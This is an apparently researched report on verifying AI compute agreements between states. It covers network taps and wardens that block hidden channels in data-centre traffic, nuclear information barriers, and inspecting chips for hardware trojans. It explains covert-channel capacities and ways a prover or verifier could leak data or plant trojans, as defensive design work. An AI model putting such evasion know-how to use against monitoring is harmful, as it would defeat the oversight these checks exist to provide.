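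Network traffic offers many places to hide a message. Each packet has a header with fields that the sender can set freely, such as the port number, which identifies one end of a connection. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, a client chooses port 5000 or port 5001 to signal a 0 or a 1. At 1,000 connections a second, the client could send 125 bytes a second, or about 10 megabytes a day.

The gateway therefore includes an active warden, a device that rewrites these fields before passing the packets on. Fixed values would remove the hidden message, but outsiders could predict them and hijack connections. The values need to be random, and neither side may choose them, because either could hide a message in its choice.

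A coin-flip protocol solves this problem. Each side's device picks a number and sends the other a cryptographic commitment to it. Once both commitments have arrived, the devices reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the two bits differ and 0 where they match. If the prover's number is 0110 and the verifier's is 1011, the result is 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to fix its number before it saw the other's.

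The devices prepare these numbers in bulk so that packets do not wait for them. The warden must use the numbers in order, and both sides can check that it does by watching its output through splitters. The warden also sets unused padding to zero and releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message too.

The verifier's hash processor then computes one hash for each agreed group of packets and sends it out over a dedicated fibre. This processor has just read the prover's traffic, so the prover needs to know that it sends nothing but hashes. Three steps deal with this:

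1. A splitter on the fibre gives the prover a copy of every bit that the processor sends. The prover has the same traffic, so it can recompute the hashes and compare them.
2. The right bits could still carry a message in their timing or in the wavelength of the light. The prover therefore runs the signal through its own re-timer, which turns the light into an electrical signal and then emits fresh light on a new schedule.
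3. The verifier now has to worry that the re-timer altered the hashes. A second splitter, placed after the re-timer, returns a copy to the verifier's hash processor, which compares it with what it sent.

The hashes leave without timestamps, because the last digits of a timestamp could hide data. Each side records the time of arrival for itself.

This arrangement works because the two sides need different claims to be true. The prover needs to know that only hashes leave, and relies on its own recomputation and re-timer to check this. The verifier needs to know that the hashes match the traffic, and relies on its own hash processor. With a shared module, a single chip would be in the TCB for both claims.

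Correct hashes can also give information away. A chatbot often sends its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If each hash covered a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the verifier could hash every possible token in advance and look up the answer. Hashing more tokens together makes this harder. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could try 5.2 × 10^20 hashes in a month. If about 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each step, the number of tokens that the chip could recover is

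log(5.2 × 10^20) / log(1,000) ≈ 7

The recommended minimum is ten tokens per message, or one hash for about every 100 packets. The splitters could not reveal this attack, because the verifier would carry it out at home on hashes it had received legitimately.

The hash processor could be fairly simple. Cankaya and colleagues suggest a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the owner configures after manufacture. A factory that doesn't know which circuit the chip will hold would find it harder to plant a trojan that targets that circuit, although some features, such as the positions of the inputs and outputs, are fixed in advance. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would send out about 320 gigabits a second. Twelve copies of a standard hashing circuit could handle that and would take up about 13% of a mid-range FPGA. The whole FPGA is far larger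 than a smart card chip, but this matters less because the two governments do not have to inspect it together.

### Checking the records behind the hashes

In Cankaya's architecture, the two sides check the sampled records in an isolated room inside the prover's data centre, so that confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form.

The room holds at least three small clusters of computers from different suppliers, with different hardware and software. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Splitters send every cluster the same inputs. Each cluster checks the records against the hashes, re-runs the AI work the prover says it did, and screens that work for violations of the agreement. A result leaves the room only if the clusters agree, and it goes through the same kind of splitting and re-timing as the tap's hashes. If the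 clusters find no problem, the result can be as short as the list of hashes they checked.

Re-running AI work takes fast processors that are far too complex to count as a minimal TCB. Cankaya proposes that each side use a small trusted device to instruct an untrusted accelerator and check its answers. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a prover show that a computation was correct without revealing its data, might eventually replace the room. For now, Cankaya treats them as a backup because they still take a lot of computation.

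### Flaws that the devices share

Cross-checking fails if one attack works on every device. Cankaya therefore argues that the devices must come from independent suppliers and share as little code and architecture as possible. Their outputs can still be identical, because the result format leaves little room for variation.

There is limited evidence that this works against a state. Aircraft, railways and spacecraft have long used redundant computers that compare results, but mostly to catch accidental faults. SAFER PATH, a research design for computing safely on processors that might contain trojans, relies on diverse hardware, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on a single FPGA. Truly independent suppliers may also be hard to find, since few companies make advanced chips.

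At the gateway, cross-checking protects the prover better than the verifier. If the verifier's hash processor leaked data, the prover would notice when it compared the hashes. If the prover had corrupted that processor to issue forged hashes, the prover would see the forgeries too but have no reason to report them. The verifier therefore has to trust its own processor and transceiver, which sit in the prover's building. Cankaya suggests using several simple taps from separate supply chains, perhaps including one from a third party. The prover would then have to make all of them forge the same plausible output.

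Each government still has to secure the supply chain for its own equipment, but this is easier than solving the problem jointly. The arrangement also favours states that make chips. Under Cankaya's rule, a country without a chip industry would have no device of its own it could trust and would have to depend on an ally.

### Disputes when the outputs differ

In Cankaya's architecture, a prover fails the check if it cannot produce data that matches a hash. If a re-run gives a different output from the recorded one, the two sides investigate. If the clusters in the room disagree, no result leaves the room and an investigation starts.

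A verifier could exploit this last rule by making its own cluster disagree on purpose. Each deliberate fault could leak one bit of the prover's secrets, because the verifier sees whether a result comes out. The two sides would need to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate, and to run tests before deployment to learn which false alarms are common. Cankaya leaves open how an investigation would reach a verdict, and how to build an alarm channel that a hostile state could not tamper with.

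Rounding can cause mismatches even in an honest re-run, because accelerators can add the same numbers in a different order and round differently at each step. Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software simulating a GPU can predict and reproduce this rounding. The prover would have to record details such as the chip model, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. The simulator is still a proof of concept and needs to run faster.

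Exact re-runs would also close the largest remaining gap in the gateway. As long as a re-run has to tolerate small differences, a prover can hide messages in its choice of tokens. Cankaya and colleagues put this at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden traffic could reach

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 4 × 10^7 bits a second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model would leak out in under three days. This is a worst case in which every GPU runs at full capacity and the attacker controls all the output. By comparison, they estimate that faked hardware failures could carry only about 1,000 bits a day. Even that might be enough for a secret job whose useful result is very short. The gateway makes it hard to get results out of the data centre, but it does not detect the hidden work.

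### Guards, transceivers and the warden

The gateway is useful only if all data leaving the data centre passes through the tapped cables. A prover who owns the building could try to send data by radio, through the power lines or as heat. Cankaya therefore calls for continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the cabling, the people who enter, and any radio or sound signals from the servers. The goal is to keep hidden channels below about a thousand bits a second, since eliminating them is much harder.

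The auditing room needs stricter protection, because the verifier's programmable computers handle model weights and customer data there, and even a few leaked bits could matter. But the room might contain only three server racks, which are much easier to guard than a whole data centre. Cankaya also argues that any verification system will need guards for the foreseeable future, since nobody can be sure that a seal will reveal tampering by a state with unknown abilities. A jointly inspected module would need guards too, because an attacker could swap it after the inspection.

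The optical parts remove only some of the doubts about hardware. A splitter copies the signal without any logic, but each side still needs a transceiver to read its copy. The design lets each side use its own transceiver, and the prover's re-timer removes anything the verifier's transceiver might have hidden in the light.

This approach is harder to apply to the warden. Both sides can check what it sends, but all the traffic passes through it, so a trojan could disable it and cut the data centre off. Checking its output would reveal the failure only after it happened. A passive tap avoids this risk because it only receives a copy of the traffic. States that worry about sabotage in a crisis would therefore need a spare path around the warden that the prover could not use to cheat.

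Nobody has yet shown the full gateway working. Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation processed about 39 megabits a second, roughly one eight-thousandth of the traffic they expect from a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Other researchers have built wardens from programmable network switches that run at 100 gigabits a second, but those designs assume that one party trusts the whole device. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. They also want specialists in cybersecurity and physical security to attack the design and test whether the two sides' checks still work when one side tries to defeat them.

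## What nuclear arms control learned from simple trusted electronics

In arguing against shared chips, Cankaya cites the record of nuclear arms control and quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". Nuclear inspection is the closest precedent for a verification module, so it matters whether the electronics actually held it back.

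Past treaties between the United States and Russia limited missiles, submarines and bombers, and counted warheads only through the launchers that carried them. Yan and Glaser write in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that a future treaty may limit the total number of warheads, including those in storage. Inspectors would then have to confirm that a closed container holds a real warhead and not a dummy. A radiation detector can help, because plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays at characteristic energies. But the full reading could also reveal the amount and arrangement of these materials in the warhead, which nuclear states keep secret.

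### A box that shows only pass or fail

An information barrier is a device that takes the secret measurement, analyses it internally and displays only whether the object passed. The state that owns the warhead, called the host, is the prover, and the inspecting state is the verifier. In arms control, certification is the process of assuring the host that the device cannot leak the measurement, and authentication is the process of assuring the inspector that the result reflects the real measurement.

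The host's need to protect secrets conflicts with the inspector's need to trust the equipment. In *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (2001), Seager, Mitchell and colleagues rank the host's secrets first and conclude that the host must supply the equipment. Under earlier missile treaties, inspectors had used their own detectors. Alexander Glaser described the problem for inspectors in Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019): if you own the weapon, build the machine and control the room, "you can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

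Designers have used two methods to decide whether an object passes inspection. An attribute system checks agreed properties, such as whether the object contains more than two kilograms of plutonium. A template system compares the object's radiation with a recording from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one that inspectors picked at random from a deployed missile. It can use a cruder detector and finish in minutes instead of hours, but someone has to protect the recording.

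### American and Russian prototypes

Brookhaven National Laboratory proposed one of the first information barriers in 1988, and American teams tried it in the field during the 1990s. The best-known successor is the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), a template system that Sandia National Laboratories developed from 1999 to 2001. TRIS grew out of a detector that the Pantex weapons plant had used since 1994 to identify stored plutonium cores.

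TRIS has two identical computers in a welded steel box, separated by a steel plate. The "red" computer reads the detector and analyzes the data, and the "black" one runs the keypad and display. They communicate by light through pinholes in the plate. Once secret data is present, the red computer can send only code numbers that select messages already stored on the black computer, so no single fault can release the data.

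The inspector has two main checks. To test the firmware, the inspector types in a number, and the device uses it to compute a hash of its own software. The result must match the hash from an identical unit whose software is known to be correct. To test the box, the inspector uses a scanner to read the crystal pattern in its welds, which differs from box to box, and to look for holes. This takes about ten minutes. Neither check examines the silicon, and the processor that computes the hash is one of the parts in doubt.

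*Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)*, by Weber, Strother and colleagues, reports other gaps in the first design. The unit that digitised the detector's pulses sat outside the protected box, and a programmable chip inside held data that the software check did not cover. Later versions digitised the pulses with an FPGA inside the box, which closed the first gap but added another complex chip to the TCB.

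Attribute systems grew larger still. In August 2000, American experts at Los Alamos showed a Russian delegation a system that needed five computers to check six properties of plutonium. A successor, built between 2005 and 2008, had one main computer running a version of Windows XP and used a simple 8-bit microcontroller as the barrier. Its designers bought parts without telling the sellers what they were for, then selected among them at random. With American support, scientists at the Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF designed a system that checked three properties. They demonstrated it at Sarov in June 2009 on multi-kilogram plutonium samples, seven years after the project that commissioned it had ended. A Chinese laboratory completed its own system in 2011.

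These devices could make the measurements they were designed for. At Pantex, TRIS reliably distinguished different weapons and components. But *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviewed the main projects and found that most teams had named simplicity as a way to build confidence but, with few exceptions, had failed to achieve it.

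### Hidden switches

A second Russian weapons laboratory, VNIITF, tried to design a dedicated processor for this job after evaluating Sandia's. *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007) describes the threat as a hidden switch, meaning anything that can selectively change the result. A device with one would give correct answers during calibration and false ones during a real inspection. The switch needs a mechanism that alters the result and a hidden channel that activates that mechanism.

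Kryukov and colleagues thought inspectors could rule out software switches if the code was short, fully documented and written in assembly language, where each line corresponds to one processor instruction, so they used no operating system. They could not rule out hardware switches in the same way, because a chip's documents do not show what is actually in the silicon. In the extreme case, they wrote, the components could together contain a "shadow processor". Buying common parts on the open market from different makers would lower the risk, but such measures "cannot fully guarantee" that no switch exists.

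The design concentrates on controlling the signals that enter and leave the processor. A shielded housing keeps out any signal that might activate a hidden switch, and sensors wipe the processor's memory if they detect an intrusion. Every result also appears after the same fixed delay, because the time taken to process a measurement could reveal something about the plutonium's composition.

The processor still had to perform at least 100 million arithmetic operations a second to pick out individual peaks in a detailed gamma spectrum. Choosing that measurement ruled out the simplest chips.

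### The barrier that Britain and Norway built together

The United Kingdom and Norway started a joint project in 2007, the first such project between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Hoibraten (2011) describes two prototypes, one built in each country to the same agreed design. Each showed a green light if fissile material was present and a red light if not. Radioactive cobalt took the place of fissile material.

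*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the teams then changed the device to test whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes was above an agreed threshold. They tried it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, and on reference samples in 2014 after improving the analysis. They also wrote the software twice, once in the high-level language Ada and once in assembly, to learn which version would be easier to authenticate. The hardware was a modern 8-bit microcontroller and other commercial parts, and the designs are public.

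The British and Norwegian governments call the result a research tool and say several factors would make it hard to use in a real inspection. They still concluded that joint design can build confidence, provided the parties first agree on a thorough specification of the data, analysis, hardware and software. This is encouraging but limited evidence for rivals, since Britain and Norway are allies and had little reason to sabotage each other's prototype.

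A 2010 exercise exposed a different problem. Norwegians played the inspectors at a British weapons site, and for security reasons the hosts would not describe how the warhead containers were built or provide plans of the building. The inspectors could not judge whether the host might fool even a perfect detector from outside, so they never settled on an inspection strategy.

### A detector built around a 1970s processor

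In 2015, Kütt and Glaser's group built an information barrier on a modern circuit board with an FPGA and a processor running Linux at 866 MHz. Parts of that board were proprietary. For the next version, Kütt and Glaser started with the processor and chose the MOS 6502, an 8-bit chip from the 1970s used in early home computers and arcade machines.

The case for using old chips in warhead inspections rests on their simplicity and age. The 6502 has only 4,237 transistors, with features about 8 microns across, and it runs at about 1 MHz. So little computing power leaves an attacker almost no room for a hidden program. Enthusiasts have also photographed the chip, recovered its complete circuit and built working copies from individual transistors, so inspectors would have a public design to compare it with. And a factory in the early 1980s could not have planted a backdoor to defeat a warhead inspection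 system that nobody had yet designed.

The prototype is an Apple IIe computer with two new expansion cards. One card supplies high voltage to a standard sodium iodide detector, which produces a pulse for each gamma ray it absorbs. The other converts the height of each pulse into a number from 0 to 255, and the computer's 6502 processor counts how often each number occurs. A measurement ends after 262,144 gamma rays, which takes a little over two minutes at a typical 2,000 a second. Welding rods containing thorium surround the detector and produce a known peak, which the program uses for calibration.

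The program then merges the 256 channels into 12 broad energy bands and compares them with the template:

χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ

Here *M*ᵢ is the count in band *i* for the inspected object, *T*ᵢ is the count for the template, and the sum runs over the 12 bands. A large χ² means the two differ by more than chance would explain. All of this fits in about 4,000 bytes of software and less than 1,500 bytes of additional memory.

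Kütt and Glaser took 150 measurements of a cobalt-60 source, which stood in for a genuine warhead, and 150 of the same source with a weak caesium-137 source added. They chose a χ² threshold of 100 arbitrarily, and it cleanly separated the two groups. The detector resolved gamma energies about as well as a modern commercial system. The experiment shows that a 6502 processor can do the arithmetic, but it did not include warheads or plutonium, so whether the method would catch a carefully made fake remains untested.

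They left hardware inspection to future work. They suggested using X-ray microscopy to compare the chip with its known circuit, or establishing the age and origin of the parts directly. Storing the program on punched cards would let inspectors read it without trusting a memory chip. A simpler computer with just the processor and some memory could replace the Apple.

The argument from age depends on the check on origin, because manufacturers still produce the 6502 and a state could make a doctored chip today and package it as an old one. The argument also doesn't cover the two expansion cards, which are new and include a commercial converter chip and a sealed power module.

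### A barrier without a processor

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes an information barrier built from about 500 separate components, such as resistors, capacitors and single transistors, with no firmware or programmable part. The components are centimetres in size, so inspectors can X-ray them, cut them open or test them on a bench.

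The device fires neutrons through the object. Slower neutrons arrive later, so arrival time indicates energy, and each isotope absorbs neutrons at particular energies. The circuit counts only neutrons that arrive in time windows agreed beforehand, and shorts all other signals to ground. The unfiltered signal passes through just 15 components. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness also sits in the beam, so inspectors can compare two objects without working out what either contains. In tests, the counts matched when the team compared highly enriched uranium plates with each other, and differed when it substituted depleted uranium.

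Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still substitute a malicious component during manufacture or shipping. They have not defined how inspectors would certify the circuit, nor have they examined the detector, power supply, cables or neutron generator.

*Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control* (Brotz, Polack et al., 2023) describes a Sandia project that aims to build one barrier for many kinds of inspection, instead of a fixed, minimal device. A reprogrammable device is more useful, but inspectors then also have to authenticate whatever program it is running.

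### How far the failure was technical

Kütt and Glaser set two conditions for success. The host must accept measurements of its classified items, and the inspector must have high confidence in the result, for which the inspector might need access to the device afterwards. They judged that no system had met both conditions after thirty years of work.

The strongest technical evidence for the verdict that Cankaya quotes concerns complex chips. Kowitt and colleagues say that current techniques cannot rule out undeclared logic among millions of transistors at a scale of about 50 nanometres, and the Russian designers conceded much the same about commercial parts in 2007. No two rival states have yet jointly taken apart a chip of a few thousand transistors and argued over the findings, so none of this evidence covers chips that simple.

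Politics also played a part. Much of the work in the 1990s was meant for a Russian storage site at Mayak, where inspectors would have confirmed that the plutonium came from weapons. Yan and Glaser note that Russia eventually decided to store only plutonium converted into unclassified forms, which made the measurement unnecessary. No treaty since then has required one. The record is good evidence against sharing a complex processor but weaker evidence against sharing a very small one.

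### What carries over to AI verification

The nuclear projects show that a simple task allows simple hardware, and this lesson carries over to AI verification. The 6502 was sufficient for Kütt and Glaser because it had to compare 12 numbers, whereas the Russian design needed a far faster chip because it analysed detailed spectra. For AI, this favours a tap that only computes hashes, rather than a guarantee processor that also redoes an accelerator's work.

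Joint design also carries over to AI verification chips. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes recent nuclear work as moving towards simple hardware that the parties design together, and *FlexHEG*'s designers already propose joint design.

Random selection only partly carries over to AI verification chips. Buying parts without revealing their purpose works for an ordinary microcontroller, which has thousands of uses, but the manufacturer of a custom tap chip knows what it is for. Finished devices can still be sampled at random, as Aarne and Petrie propose.

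The data rates are very different. Kütt and Glaser's device needs about 50 microseconds to record one gamma ray as a single byte, which limits it to

20,000 × 8 = 160,000 bits a second

Cankaya and colleagues expect 320 gigabits a second at their gateway, which is two million times as much. Any chip that fast is far more complex than a 6502. Being old would also protect it much less, because fast network chips have long been attractive targets for spies, whether or not anyone foresaw an AI treaty.

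A few barriers could serve a warhead inspection, while an AI agreement might need taps across many data centres. Norway and the United Kingdom found that authenticating equipment and then keeping it under guard were "elaborate and time-consuming processes" even for a single design. A barrier also works for minutes, shows one result and can then go back under seal, but a tap runs for years in the prover's building and sends out a constant stream of hashes.

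Continuous operation also weakens the Russian defence against hidden switches. Shielding can keep stray signals away from a processor, but a tap has to read whatever traffic the prover sends, and the prover could include the trigger in it.

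## How inspection effort grows with transistor count and process node

The case for a small shared module assumes that a chip becomes much easier to inspect as it gets smaller and its features get larger. The nuclear projects offer little evidence on this, though Kowitt and colleagues doubted that inspectors could clear a chip with millions of transistors at about 50 nanometres. Researchers in Germany tried a similar inspection on four modern chips and did better than those doubts suggest.

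### From a packaged chip to a verdict

After opening a sampled chip's package, technicians can delayer the chip from the top, where the wiring is, or from the back, removing the silicon underneath to reach the transistors first.

*Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) describes removing a chip's layers from the back. The team grinds the silicon to less than 5 microns thick and takes images that show which regions hold which type of transistor. A gas then etches away the rest of the silicon, and a beam of argon ions removes the wiring layers one by one. The milled material gives off ultraviolet light, which the operators use to decide when to stop.

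A scanning electron microscope takes thousands of small overlapping images of each layer, and software stitches them together. Programs made for panoramic photos do this badly because they look for distinctive features, and a chip has long stretches of identical ones. *Automated Stitching of Chip Images* (2024), on the blog bunnie studios, describes a program that the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang wrote to stitch infrared images of chips. The program needs a person's help a couple of times per chip, and more often when the chip has many large, regular arrays. Memory is such an array, and it takes up most of a smart card chip.

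If the inspectors have a layout they trust, software lays the images over it. Most of a chip's logic consists of standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform one simple function. The layout gives the type and position of every cell, so the software only has to decide whether the image at each position looks like the expected cell. A mistake usually causes one false alarm, which a person can check.

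Without a trusted layout, inspectors have to extract the netlist from the images. The software must identify every cell without labels and trace every wire and via (a vertical connection between layers) through the whole chip. One misread via changes the extracted circuit. Engineers must then work out what the unnamed gates are for. At 10 nanometres, DiBattista and colleagues found that the brightness of individual metal lines varied so much that tracing them with fixed rules was "difficult if not impossible". Machine-learning methods showed much more promise in first attempts under RAVEN, a programme funded by the US intelligence agencies' research arm to analyse whole 10-nanometre chips.

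This difference in effort is a practical reason for two governments to design a module together. Both would then have the layout, and each could use its own software to check that it matches the netlist. They would need the microscope only to compare the chip with the layout, whereas a state that received a rival's closed chip would have to extract the whole design from it.

### Counting pixels

The number of pixels that a microscope must record gives a first estimate of the work:

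pixels = area × layers ÷ (pixel size)²

Nvidia's H100 accelerator has an area of 814 mm². At 5 nanometres per pixel, one layer takes

814 × 10^12 nm² ÷ 25 nm² ≈ 3.3 × 10^13 pixels

A chip of 5 mm² with features coarse enough for 40-nanometre pixels takes

5 × 10^12 nm² ÷ 1,600 nm² ≈ 3.1 × 10^9 pixels

The accelerator needs about 10,000 times as many pixels per layer as the small chip. A microscope that continuously records ten million pixels a second would finish a layer of the small chip in about five minutes and a layer of the accelerator in 38 days. If the small chip has ten layers and the accelerator has 100, imaging the whole small chip would take under an hour and imaging the whole accelerator would take about ten years. Ten years is too high, since the wires in the upper layers are wider and need fewer pixels, but several microscopes would still have to work for a long time on each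 accelerator.

Pixel size has a large effect because the formula squares it. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that good images of a chip's contact layer, which joins the transistors to the wiring, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer. Pixels a quarter as wide would produce that ratio.

By the same formula, moving a circuit to an older process node would not cut the pixel count much, because the pixels grow along with the transistors. The microscope records about 400 pixels per transistor for the H100, which has 80 billion transistors, and about 800 for the 5 mm² chip if it has four million, like a smart card chip. The small chip is quick to photograph mainly because it has 20,000 times fewer transistors. An older node would still allow a simpler microscope and usually mean fewer layers.

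The formula leaves out the time spent moving and focusing the microscope, preparing samples, and replacing the ones ruined in preparation. It also leaves out the analysis, including checking false alarms by hand.

### Four chips from 90 to 28 nanometres

The best public measurement of inspection effort comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 paper by Puschner, Moos and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum, the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and partner institutions. The researchers split into a red team, which planted changes, and a blue team, which had to find them without knowing where they were.

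Moos had designed the four chips during a PhD and had them manufactured, so the researchers had both the chips and their layouts. The red team could not alter finished silicon, so it altered the layouts, which produced the same kind of mismatch between chip and design that a dishonest factory would. It made ten changes to each layout at random positions, or 40 among 3.4 million cells. Four of the ten mimicked an added logic cell by showing only filler where the chip had a working cell. The other six mimicked the replacement of one logic cell with another.

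The blue team milled each chip open from the back, etched away the silicon with choline hydroxide and photographed the lowest layer. Its software aligned the stitched image with the layout by rotating and scaling it and correcting the slight trapezoid shape caused by small stitching errors. The software then cut out the image of each cell. To find added cells, it looked for vias where the layout showed filler. To find replaced cells, it compared each one with a reference image of its supposed type, and on difficult chips it also compared the pattern of vias.

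| Process node | Cells | Area | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time | Software time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

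The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 16 added cells. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, which also produced most of the false alarms. Debris or dust caused 161 of the false alarms across the four chips. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, a single speck can hide a whole row of cells at 28 nanometres, and the team expected a clean room and a microscope built for chips to help.

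Microscope time per square millimetre rose from about 16 hours at 90 nanometres to 37 at 28, while time per 100,000 cells fell from 7.5 hours to 2.5. Four chips are too few to establish a trend, and the 40-nanometre chip took longer than the chips at the adjacent nodes. But the figures are consistent with the pixel formula, in which the number of cells affects microscope time more than the node does.

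Measured rates give far longer times than the idealised five minutes. At the rate for 90 nanometres, one layer of a 5 mm² chip would take about 81 hours. At the rate for 28 nanometres, one layer of the H100 would take three and a half years, or about 14 years if its finer features needed pixels half as wide.

Inspection time also grows in proportion to the number of chips sampled. Suppose an agreement needs 1,000 modules with one such chip in each, and inspectors take apart a quarter of them. If ten modules had been altered, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. One microscope would need about two years and four months to photograph the lowest layer of all 250 chips, and ten microscopes would need about three months. Two governments could do this for a small chip but not for an accelerator.

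The experiment was easier for the inspectors than inspection under a treaty would be. As is common in hardware security research, Puschner and colleagues assumed that only the factory or a shipper was hostile. The red team placed its changes at random, while a real attacker would choose changes that are hard to see. The blue team also photographed only the lowest layer, so it would have missed a change confined to the wiring above. To rule out such changes, inspectors would have to photograph the other layers too.

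### Why the finest chip was the hardest

Puschner and colleagues could not tell whether they had missed three cells because the images were poor or because the cells really looked alike. Better microscopes would solve the problem only if poor images were the cause. To find out, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues re-examined the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026).

They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias, which show up as bright dots. For each type of cell, they lined up 50 examples and kept only the dots that appeared in most of them, which removed nearly all the noise. They then compared every pair of cell types that had the same width and different functions. Each pair's score is the number of matching vias divided by the number of distinct vias in the two cells. If 12 of 16 match, the score is 0.75. Two cells with a score of 1 are indistinguishable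 by this method.

The average similarity score was between 0.35 and 0.37 at 90, 65 and 40 nanometres, and 0.5 at 28 nanometres. The 28-nanometre library, the set of cells the foundry offers designers, had five pairs of cells with a score of 1. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one such pair each, and the 65-nanometre library had none, though its closest pair scored 0.97. Most of the closest matches in the 28- and 90-nanometre libraries were cells with opposite functions, such as one that passes a signal unchanged and one that inverts it.

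Dorschel and colleagues conclude that some cells look alike because of the libraries, so sharper images of the same kind would not tell them apart. They expect the problem to worsen at still finer nodes, but the evidence for this is thin because they had only one library per node and saw no steady trend between 90 and 40 nanometres. Their results do show that choosing an older node will not by itself eliminate look-alike cells.

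The new method also did better on the original task. It found all 24 replaced cells, with 30 false alarms at 90 nanometres, 16 at 40 and 91 at 28. At 65 nanometres it produced more than 5,000 false alarms because the software mistook bright specks in the images for vias. The computing ran on an ordinary laptop and took about a day for the 28-nanometre chip. Each chip also needed two to four hours of manual review.

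False alarms could become the largest part of the inspection work on a large chip. At the 28-nanometre rate of 91 for every 1.47 million cells, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 62,000, which would take a person about 1,030 hours to check at a minute each. Inspectors could clear many of these by checking the same spot on a second chip, since dust is unlikely to land on the same cell twice, but they would then have to photograph that chip too.

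Look-alike cells are easier to deal with, at least for the module's designer. Dorschel and colleagues told the design software not to use the nine cell types that made up the five identical pairs at 28 nanometres. This made the chip 0.013% larger, increased its power use by 0.022%, and changed its timing by 0.047%. A dishonest factory could still insert one of the forbidden cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Designers need to examine a library only once to learn which cells to avoid. Dorschel and colleagues also want foundries to make libraries in which no two cell types share a via pattern.

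### Looking through the back of a working chip

All these methods destroy the chip, so inspectors never examine the one that goes into service. X-rays can image an intact chip, but a detailed image requires a synchrotron, a machine the size of a building. Infrared imaging is cheaper. The method in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) works because silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres, where ordinary camera sensors still detect some light.

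Infrared inspection uses a digital camera with its infrared filter removed, a microscope lens and a pair of infrared lamps. The light enters the back of the chip, reflects off the lowest layer of metal and returns to the camera. The method works on chips already soldered to a circuit board, as long as the package leaves the back of the silicon bare, which some common packages do. An automated version takes seconds per square millimetre, according to bunnie studios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*.

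Infrared imaging is faster but has lower resolution, because infrared light cannot show features much smaller than a micron. Huang's sharpest early images had pixels about 1.13 microns wide. At that size, the pixel formula gives about four million pixels for a 5 mm² chip, compared with three billion for the electron microscope. A logic gate at 28 nanometres is about 0.8 microns tall, which is less than the width of one pixel.

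How much an inspector can see depends heavily on the process node. At 130 nanometres, the method has a reasonable chance of counting every gate on a chip. At 22 nanometres, it can rule out hidden logic larger than a couple of dozen flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. At any node, it shows large blocks such as an extra processor or memory. It reveals little about the wiring above the lowest metal layer, and it cannot show changes to the impurities in the silicon.

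Huang proposes to cover some of these gaps with an electrical test that uses a scan chain, which links the chip's flip-flops into a string so that a tester can load a pattern of bits, let the logic run and read out the result. Chipmakers already use this test to find manufacturing defects. On its own, the test is easy to defeat, because a trojan can detect it and output correct results until it ends. But such a trojan needs extra gates to compute both the correct and the malicious results, and the camera limits how many extra gates can be there.

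Finer nodes need tests that are harder to fake. At 130 nanometres, a simple scan chain may be enough. At 22 nanometres, Huang suggests splitting the chain into segments and feeding them unpredictable patterns, so that faking the test would take dozens of gates. On the most advanced nodes, it would have to take hundreds. This was still a plan in April 2024, when Huang had not yet written the software to count gates automatically and had no proof of how much logic a trojan needs to pass a given test.

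For a treaty, infrared inspection is most useful alongside the electron microscope. Inspectors could fully dismantle a sample of modules and photograph all the others in infrared, including those already in service, though they would have to open the enclosure each time. This would make it much harder to swap a chip after the inspection. Inspectors would still miss alterations too small for the camera to detect.

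### A chip built to be inspected

The Baochip-1x, which Huang helped design, is a commercial test of these ideas. TSMC makes the 22-nanometre security chip, and its package was chosen to allow infrared inspection. bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x* lists a 350 MHz main processor, 2 mebibytes of working memory, 4 mebibytes of permanent storage and encryption circuits. At six transistors per bit, the working memory alone has about 100 million transistors, 25 times as many as a whole smart card chip.

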